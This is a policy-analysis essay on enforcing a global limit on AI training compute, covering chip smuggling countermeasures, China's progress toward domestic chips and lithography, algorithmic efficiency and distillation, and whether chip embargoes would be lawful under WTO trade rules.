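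States would have to share their records to track chips across borders. A chip may be designed in California, made in Taiwan, built into a server in Mexico and sold through Singapore to a data center in Malaysia. Each government sees only one or two of these steps. If Singapore records that 10,000 chips left for Malaysia and Malaysia records that 7,000 arrived, only someone with both records will notice the missing 3,000. The Montreal Protocol's parties adopted import and export licensing in 1997 for the same reason.

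### Checking where a chip is

Location verification lets the owner of a chip prove roughly where it is without a visit from an inspector. A trusted server sends the chip a message, and the chip returns an answer that only it could have produced. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 200 kilometers per millisecond in optical fiber. If a server in Kuala Lumpur receives the answer within two milliseconds, the chip must be within about 200 kilometers of it and therefore outside China.

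The test can prove that a chip is near a server but not that it is far away, because a slow network also delays the response. If an owner stops responding, investigators have a reason to visit but learn nothing else. Older chips may lack the features needed to respond securely. The test also doesn't identify who is using the chip, so a chip in a Malaysian data center would pass even if it were rented to a Chinese developer.

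CNAS recommended that chip designers add location verification in software. It said BIS could encourage this through export licenses that require buyers abroad to prove periodically that their chips are not in China. Nvidia has since developed location software that customers can choose to install, but smugglers are unlikely to do so. The pending Chip Security Act would require location verification for controlled chips.

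This countermeasure needs less cooperation between states than any other. Nvidia could collect responses from its own chips worldwide and tell the US government which ones did not respond. This suits American export controls better than it would suit a compute limit, because the other members would be revealing the locations of their data centers to an American company. They would want the same information about data centers in the United States.

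### Checking who the customer is

Sellers and data centers can also investigate their customers. The November rule requires "robust due diligence", including checks for direct and indirect ownership by people in embargoed countries. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* opened the way to licenses for H200 sales to China, with conditions that include customer checks, lists of remote users and third-party testing.

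Past cases give mixed evidence on such checks. A $120 million order that a broker arranged for a Chinese appliance company was large enough to require a site inspection by Nvidia. But the inspection was meant to confirm that the equipment had been installed properly, and the order is still on Epoch AI's list of diverted chips. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors say that the buyer could not store or use most of the servers. The seller might have discovered this by asking to see the buyer's data center, but the people accused of arranging the sales worked for the seller.

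Companies are poor at policing sales that earn them money, as CoCom's members learned from the Toshiba Machine case. Checks work better when a seller stands to lose more from a bad sale than it gains. CNAS calculated that several 2024 smuggling cases could each have led to penalties of more than $200 million.

A front company's owner is often hard to trace across borders, because the company register that lists the owner may be in a third country. Customer checks would be much stronger if members of an agreement opened their company registers to one another. To enforce a compute limit, data centers would also have to report how much computing each large customer uses and for what kind of work. A customer's nationality matters less under such a limit, since customers from member states can break it too.

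### Inspectors and informants

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has to follow up on missing chips and suspicious customers. When the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) published its study in June 2025, BIS had a total budget of $191 million, of which about $55 million went to enforcing export controls. CNAS estimated that smugglers likely made about $140 million in profit in just three reported cases. It supported a White House request to raise the BIS budget to $313 million and argued that fines would pay for the increase.

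More money would help only if officials were free to use it. Treasury Secretary Bessent said in November 2026 that four agencies had wanted to blacklist Megaspeed but that the Commerce Department, which was in charge, had not done so. The government had enough staff to suspect the company, but its agencies could not agree on what to do. An international coalition would have this problem in several governments.

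American inspectors also need permission to enter a data center in another country, while local inspectors do not. Malaysia said on 12 November that it was considering a law to supervise data centers and the use of advanced chips (박, 2026, *美, 동남아 데이터센터 정조준…중국 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단*). Ong Kian Ming, a former Malaysian deputy trade minister quoted in the same article, expects the American rule to reduce demand for AI computing across Southeast Asia. Malaysia therefore has a commercial incentive to show that its data centers can be trusted, but also to avoid examining its best customers too closely.

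Informants may be the most cost-effective way to detect smuggling. An informant's letter exposed the Toshiba sale, and large-scale smuggling involves many people who could report it. CNAS wants Congress to pay informants, following the example of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, whose informants can receive 10 to 30 percent of the penalty. That program has led to between $7 billion and $22 billion in penalties since 2011. Senators from both parties introduced a bill to create a similar program for export controls in April 2025. A single supplier state could run such a program for informants anywhere in the world, though an informant in a holdout country would face a much greater risk than one in Singapore.

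## How long the chokepoints will last

A country that could make its own AI chips would not need to smuggle them. China is the only likely holdout trying to replace every foreign step of the supply chain. As of late 2026, it designs usable chips and makes them in limited numbers on imported machines, but it has no working substitute for the most advanced of those machines. Even if its progress stopped there, better algorithms would keep reducing the number of chips it needed.

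### Chip design

Huawei's best AI chip of 2026, the Ascend 950, performs about 10^15 8-bit operations per second. According to Epoch AI, that is half the speed of Nvidia's H100, which first shipped in 2022. Nvidia's current B300 is nearly seven times as fast as the Ascend 950 in 4-bit operations, and Epoch AI expects the gap between the two companies' best chips to reach about 17.5 times in 2027. The gap in practice is probably wider than these rated speeds suggest, because Nvidia's software uses more of each chip's capacity.

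Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* rates the Ascend 950 higher than Epoch AI does, placing one version, the 950PR, between the H100 and its successor, the H200. Number formats may explain the disagreement. The Ascend 950 is about as fast with 4-bit numbers as the H100 is with 8-bit numbers, and the H100 has no native 4-bit mode. Developers have mostly trained large models with 8 or 16 bits, so Epoch AI's comparison is more relevant to a limit on training.

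Huawei makes up for slower chips by linking more of them. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 chips, and a system with up to 8,192 is due at the end of 2026. CloudMatrix draws nearly four times as much power as comparable Nvidia systems. That would put a company selling AI services at a disadvantage, but it might not deter a government that wanted a single prohibited model.

Software is a bigger obstacle to training models on Huawei's Ascend chips than to running finished ones. The Chinese company DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, but it couldn't complete a run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and it went back to Nvidia. Tao reports that an open-source project now lists several Ascend systems that can run DeepSeek's V4-Pro.

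Huawei is also speeding up its chip releases. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reported that the training version of the company's next chip will arrive three quarters earlier than planned, and that Huawei admits it cannot meet demand.

### Fabrication without EUV

Chinese factories print their finest circuits with the older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. They have to expose the same layer several times to get fine enough patterns, and each extra exposure takes time and can introduce errors. The best process the Chinese foundry SMIC uses in volume fits 113 million transistors into a square millimeter, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process used for Nvidia's newest chips. Epoch AI expects SMIC to get no further than the equivalent of a 5-nanometer process before the end of the decade.

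SMIC does not publish its yields, the share of chips that work, so outsiders have to assume them. If defects fall at random, the yield is e^(−DA), where D is the number of defects per square millimeter and A is the chip's area. Epoch AI illustrates this with a Huawei phone chip of 137 square millimeters and an assumed yield of 70 percent, which makes D about 0.0026. At that defect rate, 18 percent of 665-square-millimeter pieces of silicon would work, and 35 percent of 400-square-millimeter ones. This is probably why Huawei, which built its 2025 chip from two of the larger pieces, uses two of the smaller ones in the Ascend 950. The actual yields could be quite different, but larger chips would still have lower yields than smaller ones.

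Epoch AI's median estimate is that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* assumed a higher number to show that Huawei would fall far behind even then. Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, cites lower figures from the Institute for Progress, another think tank.

| Estimate for 2026 | Huawei's output | Compared with | Share |
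|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 1.5 million chips, equal to 880,000 H100s | Nvidia's output, equal to 23 million H100s | Under 4%; at most 6% |
| Council on Foreign Relations | 2 million chips | Nvidia's output | About 4% |
| Institute for Progress, cited by Feith | Equal to 62,000–160,000 B300s | US output, equal to 6.89 million B300s | 1–2% |

All three are models rather than counts, and they leave out other Chinese chip designers. One of these designers, Cambricon, planned to deliver 500,000 chips in 2026, according to Chan's congressional testimony, *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (2026).

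### High-bandwidth memory

*China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reports that no Chinese company was making high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in volume in late November 2026. Huawei was shipping HBM under its own name without saying who made it.

Epoch AI estimates that only 240,000 of the 1.5 million chips use Chinese high-bandwidth memory, and Downing's report suggests that even that estimate may be too high. Epoch AI estimates that another 750,000 use a slower kind of memory, which Chinese factories can make. The rest use foreign memory. About 430,000 have memory that Huawei stockpiled before American controls took effect or that smugglers brought in during 2025, and about 80,000 have memory smuggled in 2026.

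Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory in the last months of 2024, and Epoch AI expects them to use up that supply in 2026. After that, Huawei will depend on smugglers and on CXMT, China's largest memory maker. CXMT's capacity for high-bandwidth memory is projected to grow from 30,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 100,000 two years later. With only Chinese memory, Huawei could then make the equivalent of about a million H100s a year, roughly 1 percent of Nvidia's output.

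Chan says the main near-term bottleneck is fabrication rather than memory, and reports that Chinese foundries plan to increase their output of advanced wafers fivefold within one to two years. Huawei's choices support Epoch AI's view, because the company probably would not have put slower memory in half of its chips if it could get enough faster memory.

### The EUV prototype

Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) reported that Chinese scientists had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machine in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen. According to a summary by TrendForce (2025), they finished it in early 2025, using some components from older ASML machines. The prototype produced EUV light but no working chips. The government wanted chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

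China's EUV machine was still a prototype in August 2026 and had produced no chips, according to James (2026), *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*. In October, Richard Yu, a senior Huawei executive, confirmed that China was developing EUV machines but gave no timetable, according to WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026).

That same month a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, showed an EUV light source that it says is 90 percent Chinese-made. It produces 15 watts, according to *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026), while ASML's production machines use 250 watts or more. A weak source takes longer to expose each wafer, so a factory using it would make far fewer chips. Langdao Silex expects to sell its source within three to five years, but the source would still have to be built into a lithography machine.

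Experts quoted in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubt that China can build a viable EUV machine within a decade. Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University in Seoul thinks China's announcements of EUV progress may be meant partly to persuade the United States that its restrictions are pointless. Forecasts range from 2028, a government target, to beyond 2036. Epoch AI's guess of some time after 2030 seems a reasonable middle estimate.

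China is further along with DUV machines. Potkin reported in July 2026, in *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools, source says*, that a state-owned company, Aishengna, had begun making them. It reportedly plans to make about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027, while James puts ASML's output at 130 a year. The Chinese machines need more testing and remain far from matching ASML's, but they would give Chinese factories a fallback if ASML could no longer sell to them or service their machines.

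### Why copying one step is not enough

A country can appear to have replaced a step in the chip supply chain while still depending on foreign parts for it. *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that the leading Chinese DUV machine, which SMIC and Huawei are testing, uses projection lenses from the German firm Zeiss. Zeiss says it sells lithography optics only to ASML, so it is unclear how China got them. Engineers who took apart Huawei's 2025 chip also found foreign parts, including processor dies made by TSMC and memory made by Samsung or SK hynix.

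When China eases one shortage, another can still hold it back. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Chinese suppliers can give Huawei, and gets 2.7 times as much computing power from each gigabyte. Together, these give Nvidia nearly 200 times as much computing power. By 2028 the memory gap should shrink to 11 times, but Nvidia's faster chips should get nine times as much computing power from each gigabyte, so the total gap would still be about 100 times, half what it was in 2026.

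### A fixed ceiling is easier to reach than Nvidia

Most of these comparisons measure China against a competitor that keeps improving. China's position is much stronger when measured against a compute limit, which is a fixed number.

Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 990,000 Ascend chips with Chinese memory in 2026. Together, they would have the rated speed of about 500,000 H100s. At 40 percent of that speed, they could finish a training run of 10^27 FLOP, Aguirre's proposed ceiling, in about two months. But three quarters of them have slow memory and are better suited to running models than training them. The other 240,000 alone would need about eight months, or 16 if poor software halved their speed.

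China also has many foreign chips. Epoch AI's earlier estimate of smuggling implies that China had computing power equal to about two million H100s at the end of 2025, enough to complete the same run in two weeks. Domestic production would let China replace those chips as they wore out.

Refusing to supply China therefore could not keep its training runs under 10^27 FLOP today, let alone under MIRI's ceiling of 10^24. A ceiling of 10^29 would hold for longer, since a million H100s would need about eight years to reach it, but it would permit far larger models than either plan intends. In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario for 2030, Huawei makes the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s in a single year, which could finish a 10^29 run in five to eight months.

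The best argument for patience is that the American controls become more punishing over time, because each new frontier model needs many more chips than the last. Chris McGuire, who worked on the controls in the Biden White House, makes this argument in a podcast with Mallaby, *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren't Working*. It is a good argument for controls in a race, but a weaker one under a shared cap, where the frontier stops moving.

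### Why machine controls last longer

The record so far supports controlling chipmaking machines more strictly than chips. Before 2023, Nvidia had at least 90 percent of China's AI chip market. By 2025, Chinese chips had nearly 41 percent, according to figures that Chan cites. The Netherlands has refused to license EUV machines for export to China since 2019, and China has not yet made a working chip with an EUV machine of its own.

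EUV machines are harder to smuggle than chips, partly because there are so few of them. Smugglers can hide a few hundred chips among millions, but an EUV machine fills many crates, and ASML knows every customer and sends its engineers to maintain the equipment. Parts are easier to move, as the Shenzhen prototype shows. A holdout that copies a machine still has to produce it reliably, equip a factory and improve the yield before it gets many chips. Smuggled chips can be used immediately, but these delays give the suppliers several years of warning.

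Controls on chipmaking machines have little effect on machines already delivered. SMIC makes Huawei's chips on DUV equipment that it was allowed to buy, and it can keep doing so for as long as it can maintain that equipment. Controls adopted after a holdout has equipped its factories would mostly limit further growth.

Holdouts can also look for ways to make chips with fewer controlled machines. Huawei plans to stack two layers of circuits, a technique it calls LogicFolding, to fit in more transistors without printing them smaller. Epoch AI expects the first AI chip made this way in 2030. Stacking large AI chips is hard because one bad layer ruins both. At the defect rate in the phone-chip example, only about 1 percent of pairs of 800-square-millimeter pieces would work.

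But present export controls don't cover most of the machines that bond the layers. China's share of sales at Besi, the leading maker of one type, rose from about 27 percent in the first half of 2025 to 45 percent in the fourth quarter. To close this route, supplier countries would have to add bonding machines to their control lists before China had bought what it needed.

### Better algorithms

A limit also weakens when developers learn to do more with the same chips. Researchers measure this by the factor r by which the computation needed for a given capability falls each year. At that rate, a capability that takes C FLOP today will take C/r^t FLOP after t years, so a ceiling has to fall at the same rate to keep blocking it.

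Members would have to revise the ceiling far more often at MIRI's more recent figure of 60, for developers catching up, than at the rate of three that Scher and colleagues cite:

| Yearly rate | Ceiling becomes twice as loose in | Ceiling becomes ten times as loose in |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7.6 months | 2.1 years |
| 10 | 3.6 months | 1 year |
| 60 | 2 months | 6.7 months |

Suppose an agreement sets a ceiling of 10^27 FLOP in January 2027, and its members never want it to be more than twice as loose as they intended. If the compute needed to train a given model falls by a factor of three each year, they would have to halve the ceiling every seven or eight months, and it would be 3.7 × 10^25 FLOP by January 2030. Over those three years, the number of H100s that a holdout would need to train the same model in six months would fall from about 158,000 to about 5,900. Smugglers have already moved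 many times that number.

At a rate of 60, the holdout would need only one chip by 2030. That is hard to believe, which suggests that the higher rate applies only while a developer is catching up and can't continue for years. A developer that is catching up already knows that a method works and can often learn from the leader's published results, but once it has caught up, it has to make its own discoveries.

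A halt might reduce even the lower rate, since researchers in member states would stop publishing new methods, and testing them takes computing power. But AI now does a growing share of AI research, which could raise the rate. Treaty negotiators would have to choose a schedule without knowing which effect was stronger.

A shortage of chips has pushed Chinese developers toward efficiency. Chan describes several of their techniques, including designs that use only part of a model for each piece of text and ways to store a model's numbers in as few as four bits. Many of these techniques mainly reduce the computing power needed to run a model. A ceiling on training runs would not prevent that saving, which lets a holdout use a dangerous model more widely with the same chips.

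### Distillation

Developers can also save computing power through distillation. They send a stronger model many questions, collect its answers, and train their own model to produce similar ones. This way, they can give their model some of the stronger model's abilities without repeating all the work that produced them.

Chan reports that Anthropic has attributed large distillation campaigns to DeepSeek and other Chinese laboratories, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind have documented similar campaigns. The customers behind them used networks of accounts to hide their identities. Chan thinks distillation can improve a model only so far and doesn't fully explain Chinese progress, since Chinese laboratories also publish real innovations. Other analysts give distillation more weight. Tao cites a CNBC report that limits on distillation and tighter access to Nvidia's chips could together widen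 the gap between the best American and Chinese models through 2027.

A ceiling measured in FLOP barely limits distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's output. Generating a trillion tokens (short pieces of text) with a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token takes about 2 × 10^23 FLOP, or 1/5,000 of a 10^27 FLOP training run. The stronger model was trained earlier and in another country, so its training doesn't count against the holdout.

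But distillation requires an existing model to copy. If every member stopped at the ceiling, holdouts could use distillation to approach that level with little compute, but they would have no model above it to copy. The danger comes from models that were already above the ceiling when the agreement began. Members could check who uses those models and limit how many answers each customer collects, as American companies have started to do by sharing information about suspicious accounts. They could not prevent distillation from a model whose weights anyone can already download.

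### Did the controls speed up substitution?

Recent evidence on whether export controls defeat their own purpose is suggestive but not conclusive. Chan argues that American restrictions from 2019 onward put China's chip program "into high gear" and may speed it up over the medium and long term, while slowing its AI development in the near term.

The jump in Chinese chips' market share is weak evidence for this, because an embargo would raise that share even if Chinese factories made no more chips than before. If customers buy 90 foreign chips and 10 domestic ones, and an embargo removes 75 of the foreign chips, the domestic share rises from 10 to 40 percent. Huawei's output, which nearly doubled in a year, is better evidence. But many of those chips contained stockpiled or smuggled foreign parts, so their number overstates how far Chinese suppliers have replaced foreign ones.

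Changes in what companies do are stronger evidence. When TSMC made Huawei's chips, Huawei had little reason to care who built lithography machines. After the United States cut it off from TSMC in 2020, it began investing in Chinese toolmakers and helping to get their machines into factories. A Bernstein analyst quoted by Stanciuc says Huawei plays "a project management role" in the DUV effort. Aishengna was founded in August 2023, ten months after the broad American controls, and has about $1 billion of state capital. Huawei's change is hard to explain without the controls. Aishengna's founding is weaker evidence, since China had already set out in 2014 to lead every major part of the industry by 2030.

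More effort has not produced equal progress on every kind of machine, however. James describes Chinese toolmakers as far behind in lithography but strong in etching and deposition, two other steps in making a chip. The United States has restricted all three, so how hard a machine is to build seems to matter more than how badly China wants it. The controls probably did make China try harder, but nobody can tell from these data whether it will become independent sooner as a result, because we can't observe how much progress it would have made if it could still buy the best foreign machines.

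### Holdouts with and without chip factories

For a country with no chip industry, the chokepoints could last for decades. It would have to master every step of chip production that China is struggling with, but with less money and fewer engineers. Its best hope would be to buy from China. Huawei can't meet its own customers' demand, so it has few chips to spare, but that could change around 2030 if Chinese memory production grows as planned. A coalition that left China out would then lose control over the chip supply of smaller holdouts too.

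Better algorithms help both kinds of holdout. A country with 100,000 H100s would need about 290 days today for a training run of 10^27 FLOP. If it then got no new chips for five years and lost 15 percent of its stock each year, while better algorithms cut the compute needed to a third each year, it could train an equally capable model in under three days. The suppliers would therefore also have to find the chips it already owned.

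## Whether such enforcement is lawful and would be accepted

Supplier states can block chip exports on their own, but they need other governments' help to find chips already abroad. Those governments may help because they think the rules are lawful and fair, or because refusing would harm them too much. A ban on trade with countries that haven't accepted a compute limit would break basic World Trade Organization (WTO) rules unless an exception covered it, and one of the two main exceptions is clearly easier to invoke for suppliers that also limit their own compute.

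### The trade rules an embargo would break

The main WTO rules on goods are in the 1947 General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT). *Export Controls Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade* (Jaffe, 2026) tests the American chip controls against two GATT articles. A compute coalition's embargo would raise the same problems.

Under Article I, a member that gives an advantage to exports bound for one country must give the same advantage to similar exports bound for every other member. A coalition that normally approved chip sales to its own members but refused them to outsiders would conflict with this requirement.

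Article XI forbids members to ban or restrict exports through quotas, licenses or other measures, though they may tax exports. Panels, the small groups of experts who hear WTO disputes, have read this strictly. In 1988 a panel found that Japan had broken the rule partly by taking up to three months to issue export licenses for semiconductors. In 1999 another panel held that any import license that officials may refuse is a restriction. But no panel has applied either article to export controls adopted for security reasons, and Jaffe considers China's case against the American controls a close call.

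Trade restrictions adopted under a compute treaty could still be challenged at the WTO. According to WTO guidance that Jaffe cites, members should justify even the restrictions they adopt under the Montreal Protocol. States that joined the treaty would have little reason to complain, but a WTO member that stayed out would keep its right to bring a challenge. North Korea and Iran are not members, so they would have no claim.

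A waiver of WTO rules would be the cleanest solution. Members of the Kimberley Process, which certifies that rough diamonds do not finance rebel wars, have refused since 2003 to trade rough diamonds with non-members. WTO members granted a waiver to allow this and have renewed it several times. A waiver formally needs the votes of three quarters of WTO members, but in practice they decide by consensus, so China or any other holdout in the WTO could block one.

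### Turtles and even-handedness

Article XX lets members break the other rules for certain purposes, including protecting human life. A coalition that feared large training runs could kill people would not have to show that most experts agreed. In 2001 the WTO's Appellate Body upheld a French ban on asbestos and said that a government may rely in good faith on a respected minority of scientists. But the evidence against asbestos was much stronger than the evidence for any forecast about superintelligence. A WTO panel would also ask whether something less restrictive, such as selling chips under inspection, would protect people equally well.

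Even a measure with a good purpose fails if a member applies it in a way that discriminates unjustifiably between countries. The leading case is US–Shrimp, which the Appellate Body decided in 1998. The United States had banned shrimp from countries that did not make their fishing fleets use devices that let sea turtles escape from nets. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained. The Appellate Body accepted that saving turtles was a legitimate aim but found several faults in how the United States had pursued it:

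- It had negotiated a turtle treaty with countries in the Americas but had not seriously tried to negotiate with the four that complained.
- It gave countries around the Caribbean three years to adapt and others four months.
- It demanded essentially the American program, whatever the conditions elsewhere.
- It refused shrimp caught with the right devices if the country they came from was not certified.

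The United States then offered negotiations and accepted other programs that worked as well as its own. Malaysia complained again, and in 2001 the Appellate Body upheld the revised ban even though the two sides had not reached a treaty.

A compute coalition could meet most of these demands by inviting every country to negotiate, giving all of them similar time to comply, and accepting different inspection methods that work equally well. Treating individual laboratories fairly would be harder, because Trager and colleagues propose certifying whole countries. A careful laboratory in an uncertified country would lose its market because of its government. Exempting non-members that obey the limit, as the Montreal Protocol does, would help.

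Supplier countries would also have to limit their own AI compute. In 2014 China lost a WTO case over its export quotas on rare earths, which it had defended as conservation. The panel found that the quotas served industrial policy, since they reserved supplies for Chinese manufacturers. An American embargo that left American training runs unlimited would invite the same criticism. The United States would have a much better defense if it accepted the ceiling it enforced on others.

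### Who decides what security requires

The United States defends its present controls under Article XXI, not Article XX. Article XXI lets a member take any action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests" in certain circumstances. These include an emergency in international relations, and trade in arms or in other goods that directly or indirectly supply a military establishment.

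The words "it considers" suggest that each government judges for itself, and for seventy years most governments acted as if it did. In 1949 Czechoslovakia challenged American export licensing that favored Western Europe, warning that almost anything could count as contributing to a country's war potential. The other governments rejected the complaint by 17 votes to 1, without deciding whether the licensing broke Article I.

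A panel first set limits on the exception in 2019, in Russia–Traffic in Transit. After seizing Crimea, Russia had restricted goods crossing its territory from Ukraine to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. Russia said the panel had no power to review a security measure, and the United States largely agreed. The panel held instead that a government may mostly define its own security interests, but that panels decide whether an emergency exists and whether the measure could plausibly protect those interests. Russia still won, because its armed conflict with Ukraine was plainly an emergency.

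Later panels were less accommodating. In 2020, one panel accepted that Saudi Arabia faced an emergency in its relations with Qatar, but saw no plausible link between the emergency and its failure to prosecute a broadcaster that was pirating Qatari television. In 2022, panels ruled against American tariffs on steel and aluminum and an American rule on labeling goods from Hong Kong. The labeling panel said an emergency means "a breakdown or near-breakdown" in relations, and found that the dispute over human rights in Hong Kong had not reached that point.

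Jaffe therefore thinks the United States would do better with the clause on military supplies, since the Chinese military has reportedly obtained Nvidia chips despite the controls. No panel has ruled on what that clause covers. Jaffe draws on a test by the legal scholar Kentaro Ikeda, who asks how likely the goods are to reach a military, how sensitive they are, and whether the country restricting them is involved in military tension.

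By that test, the security exception would protect an embargo on China much better than one on a friendly holdout such as Switzerland. A coalition could argue that a superintelligence built anywhere threatens everyone, but it would be asking a panel to accept a forecast as an emergency. To embargo a friendly holdout, it would probably have to rely on Article XX and show that it was applying the embargo even-handedly. GATT's drafters avoided this problem for nuclear technology by writing a separate exception for fissionable materials. Article XXI also covers action to meet obligations under the UN Charter, so it would cover an embargo ordered by the Security Council, but the United States and China can each veto one.

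### China's complaint and the missing appeals court

China opened a WTO dispute over the American chip controls in December 2022. The case, DS615, was still in consultations when Jaffe wrote in 2026. China has amended its complaint three times, most recently in January 2025. The United States agreed to talk but said that national security issues are political matters that the WTO cannot review. It rejected Russia's request to join the talks and accepted Taiwan's, which cited Taiwan's 26 percent share of the world's semiconductor industry, according to a letter from USTR, the American trade office.

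In June 2026 China's Commerce Ministry again told the United States to stop "discriminatory measures", according to Xinhua's *China says U.S. abuse of export controls disrupts global semiconductor industrial, supply* (2026). But China has not forced a WTO ruling on the export controls, although the WTO sets up a panel automatically the second time a complainant asks for one. China may fear a decision that endorses the security exception, or one that it would have to apply to its own controls on minerals.

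Even if China won, it would have trouble enforcing the ruling. The WTO's Appellate Body has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019 because the United States blocks the appointment of new judges. A proposal by 132 WTO members to fill the seats failed for the 102nd time on 24 November 2026 (WTO, *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States*, 2026). A country that loses before a panel can still appeal to the Appellate Body, and the ruling has no legal force while the appeal is pending. The United States did this in February 2026 after China won a case about American clean-energy tax credits (Kanth, *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*, 2026). The European Union says that the WTO no longer guarantees a binding resolution of disputes (EEAS, *EU Statements at the Regular Dispute Settlement Meeting, 23 June 2026*,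 2026).

WTO law is therefore unlikely to stop a chip embargo backed by the United States, but it may still influence the other suppliers. Some WTO members, including the European Union, Japan and China, have agreed to settle appeals among themselves by arbitration, so China could get a binding ruling against Dutch or Japanese controls but not against American ones.

### American rules on foreign goods

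The objections to American controls are not all about whom they exclude. Many are about their reach, which depends largely on the foreign direct product rule. Under the rule, a product made abroad falls under American export law if it meets two conditions:

- It is the direct product of listed American technology or software, or comes from a factory whose essential equipment is.
- It is going to a destination, company or use that the rule names.

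If Huawei designs a chip in Shenzhen and TSMC makes it in Taiwan with American machines, the US foreign direct product rule requires TSMC to get an American license to deliver it, even though the chip never enters the United States. The United States used this rule in 2020 to cut Huawei off from TSMC. BIS (2024) later added versions aimed at the equipment for making advanced chips.

American officials cannot search a Taiwanese factory on their own authority, so they rely on foreign companies' fear of fines or of losing American technology and customers. In March 2024, three American departments jointly reminded foreign companies of their duty to comply with American rules. Aaronson (2025), in *The Dangers of AI Nationalism and Beggar-Thy-Neighbour Policies*, says that many allies adopted chip controls voluntarily but that Washington warned "and even bullied" others. Aaronson adds that constant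 changes to the rules confuse foreign companies and alienate trading partners.

The legal objection is that states generally have authority over their own territory and nationals, and a machine has no nationality. European governments raised this objection in the 1982 dispute over the Soviet gas pipeline. Because of the American embargo, Sensor, a Dutch subsidiary of a Texas company, had refused to deliver seismic equipment bound for the Soviet Union. That September, a court in The Hague held that American law did not excuse the refusal and ordered Sensor to deliver the equipment.

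China makes a similar objection in DS615, arguing that the rule compels other WTO members to follow American policy. That objection would be much weaker under a compute agreement in which each supplier controlled its own exports, because the United States would need the rule only if another supplier broke its promise. Other members might reasonably ask for a say in when the United States could use it.

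### Four reasons a country might accept a limit

Whether a rule is lawful does not determine whether governments will accept it. People who call a rule legitimate may mean that those bound by it agreed to it, that it treats them equally, that they helped to set it, or that they share in its benefits. A rule may meet only some of these standards.

| | 2025 chip tiers | MIRI's draft | Non-Proliferation Treaty | Montreal Protocol |
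|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Consent** | None; the United States acted alone | Members agree; holdouts do not | Members agree | Members agree; later cuts can bind them without a new ratification |
| **Equal treatment** | No cap on the United States or its closest allies | Same ceilings for all members | Five states may keep weapons for now | Same goal, with later deadlines for developing countries |
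| **Voice** | Public comments only | The United States and China decide at first | All members review the treaty every five years | Tighter cuts need majorities of both rich and developing members |
| **Benefits** | More chips for those who accept conditions | Supervised computing, technical help | Civil nuclear technology | Money for the costs of complying |

A government's consent to a compute limit matters most in its own courts. Singapore's case against suspected chip smugglers is based on alleged fraud, whereas a government that had joined an agreement could enforce the limit itself as domestic law.

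Equal treatment affects how willing a government is to accept further obligations after it signs. A compute limit would need new thresholds and more intrusive inspections over time, and countries that already feel unfairly treated would have a reason to refuse them.

There is some experimental evidence that having a say in a rule changes how people behave under it. In *Institutions and Behavior* (2010), the economists Pedro Dal Bó, Andrew Foster and Louis Putterman had students play a game in which each did better by not cooperating. Groups voted on whether to penalize those who took advantage of others, and a computer sometimes overrode the vote. The same penalty produced more cooperation when the players had chosen it than when the computer had. The result may not carry over from students in a laboratory to finance ministries, but the experiment separates the effect of choosing a rule from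 the effect of the rule itself.

Benefits give a country something to lose. They are also the easiest of the four to provide, because the suppliers can offer them without giving up any control.

### How the capped countries responded

The 2025 US chip tiers failed on most of these counts, and the sharpest official complaints came from US partners. Ten members of the European Union were in the top tier and 17 were under caps, although the EU is a single market. On the day the rule appeared, the European Commission expressed concern and said the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. Poland, a NATO ally that had strongly supported US policy on Ukraine, also objected to its cap.

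In CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework*, Barath Harithas expected Malaysia to lose the most, followed by India. Malaysia's data centers were on course to grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3,500 in 2027. The rule's stated aim was to keep capped countries at least a generation behind the frontier. Harithas thought this would cause resentment even in countries with no realistic hope of reaching the frontier, because being told "you are not allowed to try" is different from being told they were never going to win.

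Harithas predicted that governments subject to the caps would comply in public while looking for ways around the limits. They might pool their allowances, design simpler chips of their own, or build on freely available Chinese models. The United States abandoned the rule before anyone could test this prediction, and Harithas had expected the Trump administration to keep it, so his forecasts deserve some caution.

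Some countries stood to gain from the new rule, because buyers in parts of the Middle East and Central Asia had needed a license for any advanced chip and could now buy small quantities without one. The United Arab Emirates had spent months negotiating with Washington and was well placed to win a larger allowance. Governments seem to have judged the caps partly by comparing them with their previous access to chips, so a compute agreement would probably meet less resistance if it began before countries built data centers that depended on unlimited supply.

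### What other governments want

Countries that do not make chips mostly ask for more computing power. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, said that governing AI also means ensuring access for all, especially in the Global South, where computing power and talent are most lacking. In 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese-sponsored resolution on helping developing countries build AI capacity. More than 140 countries co-sponsored it, including the United States.

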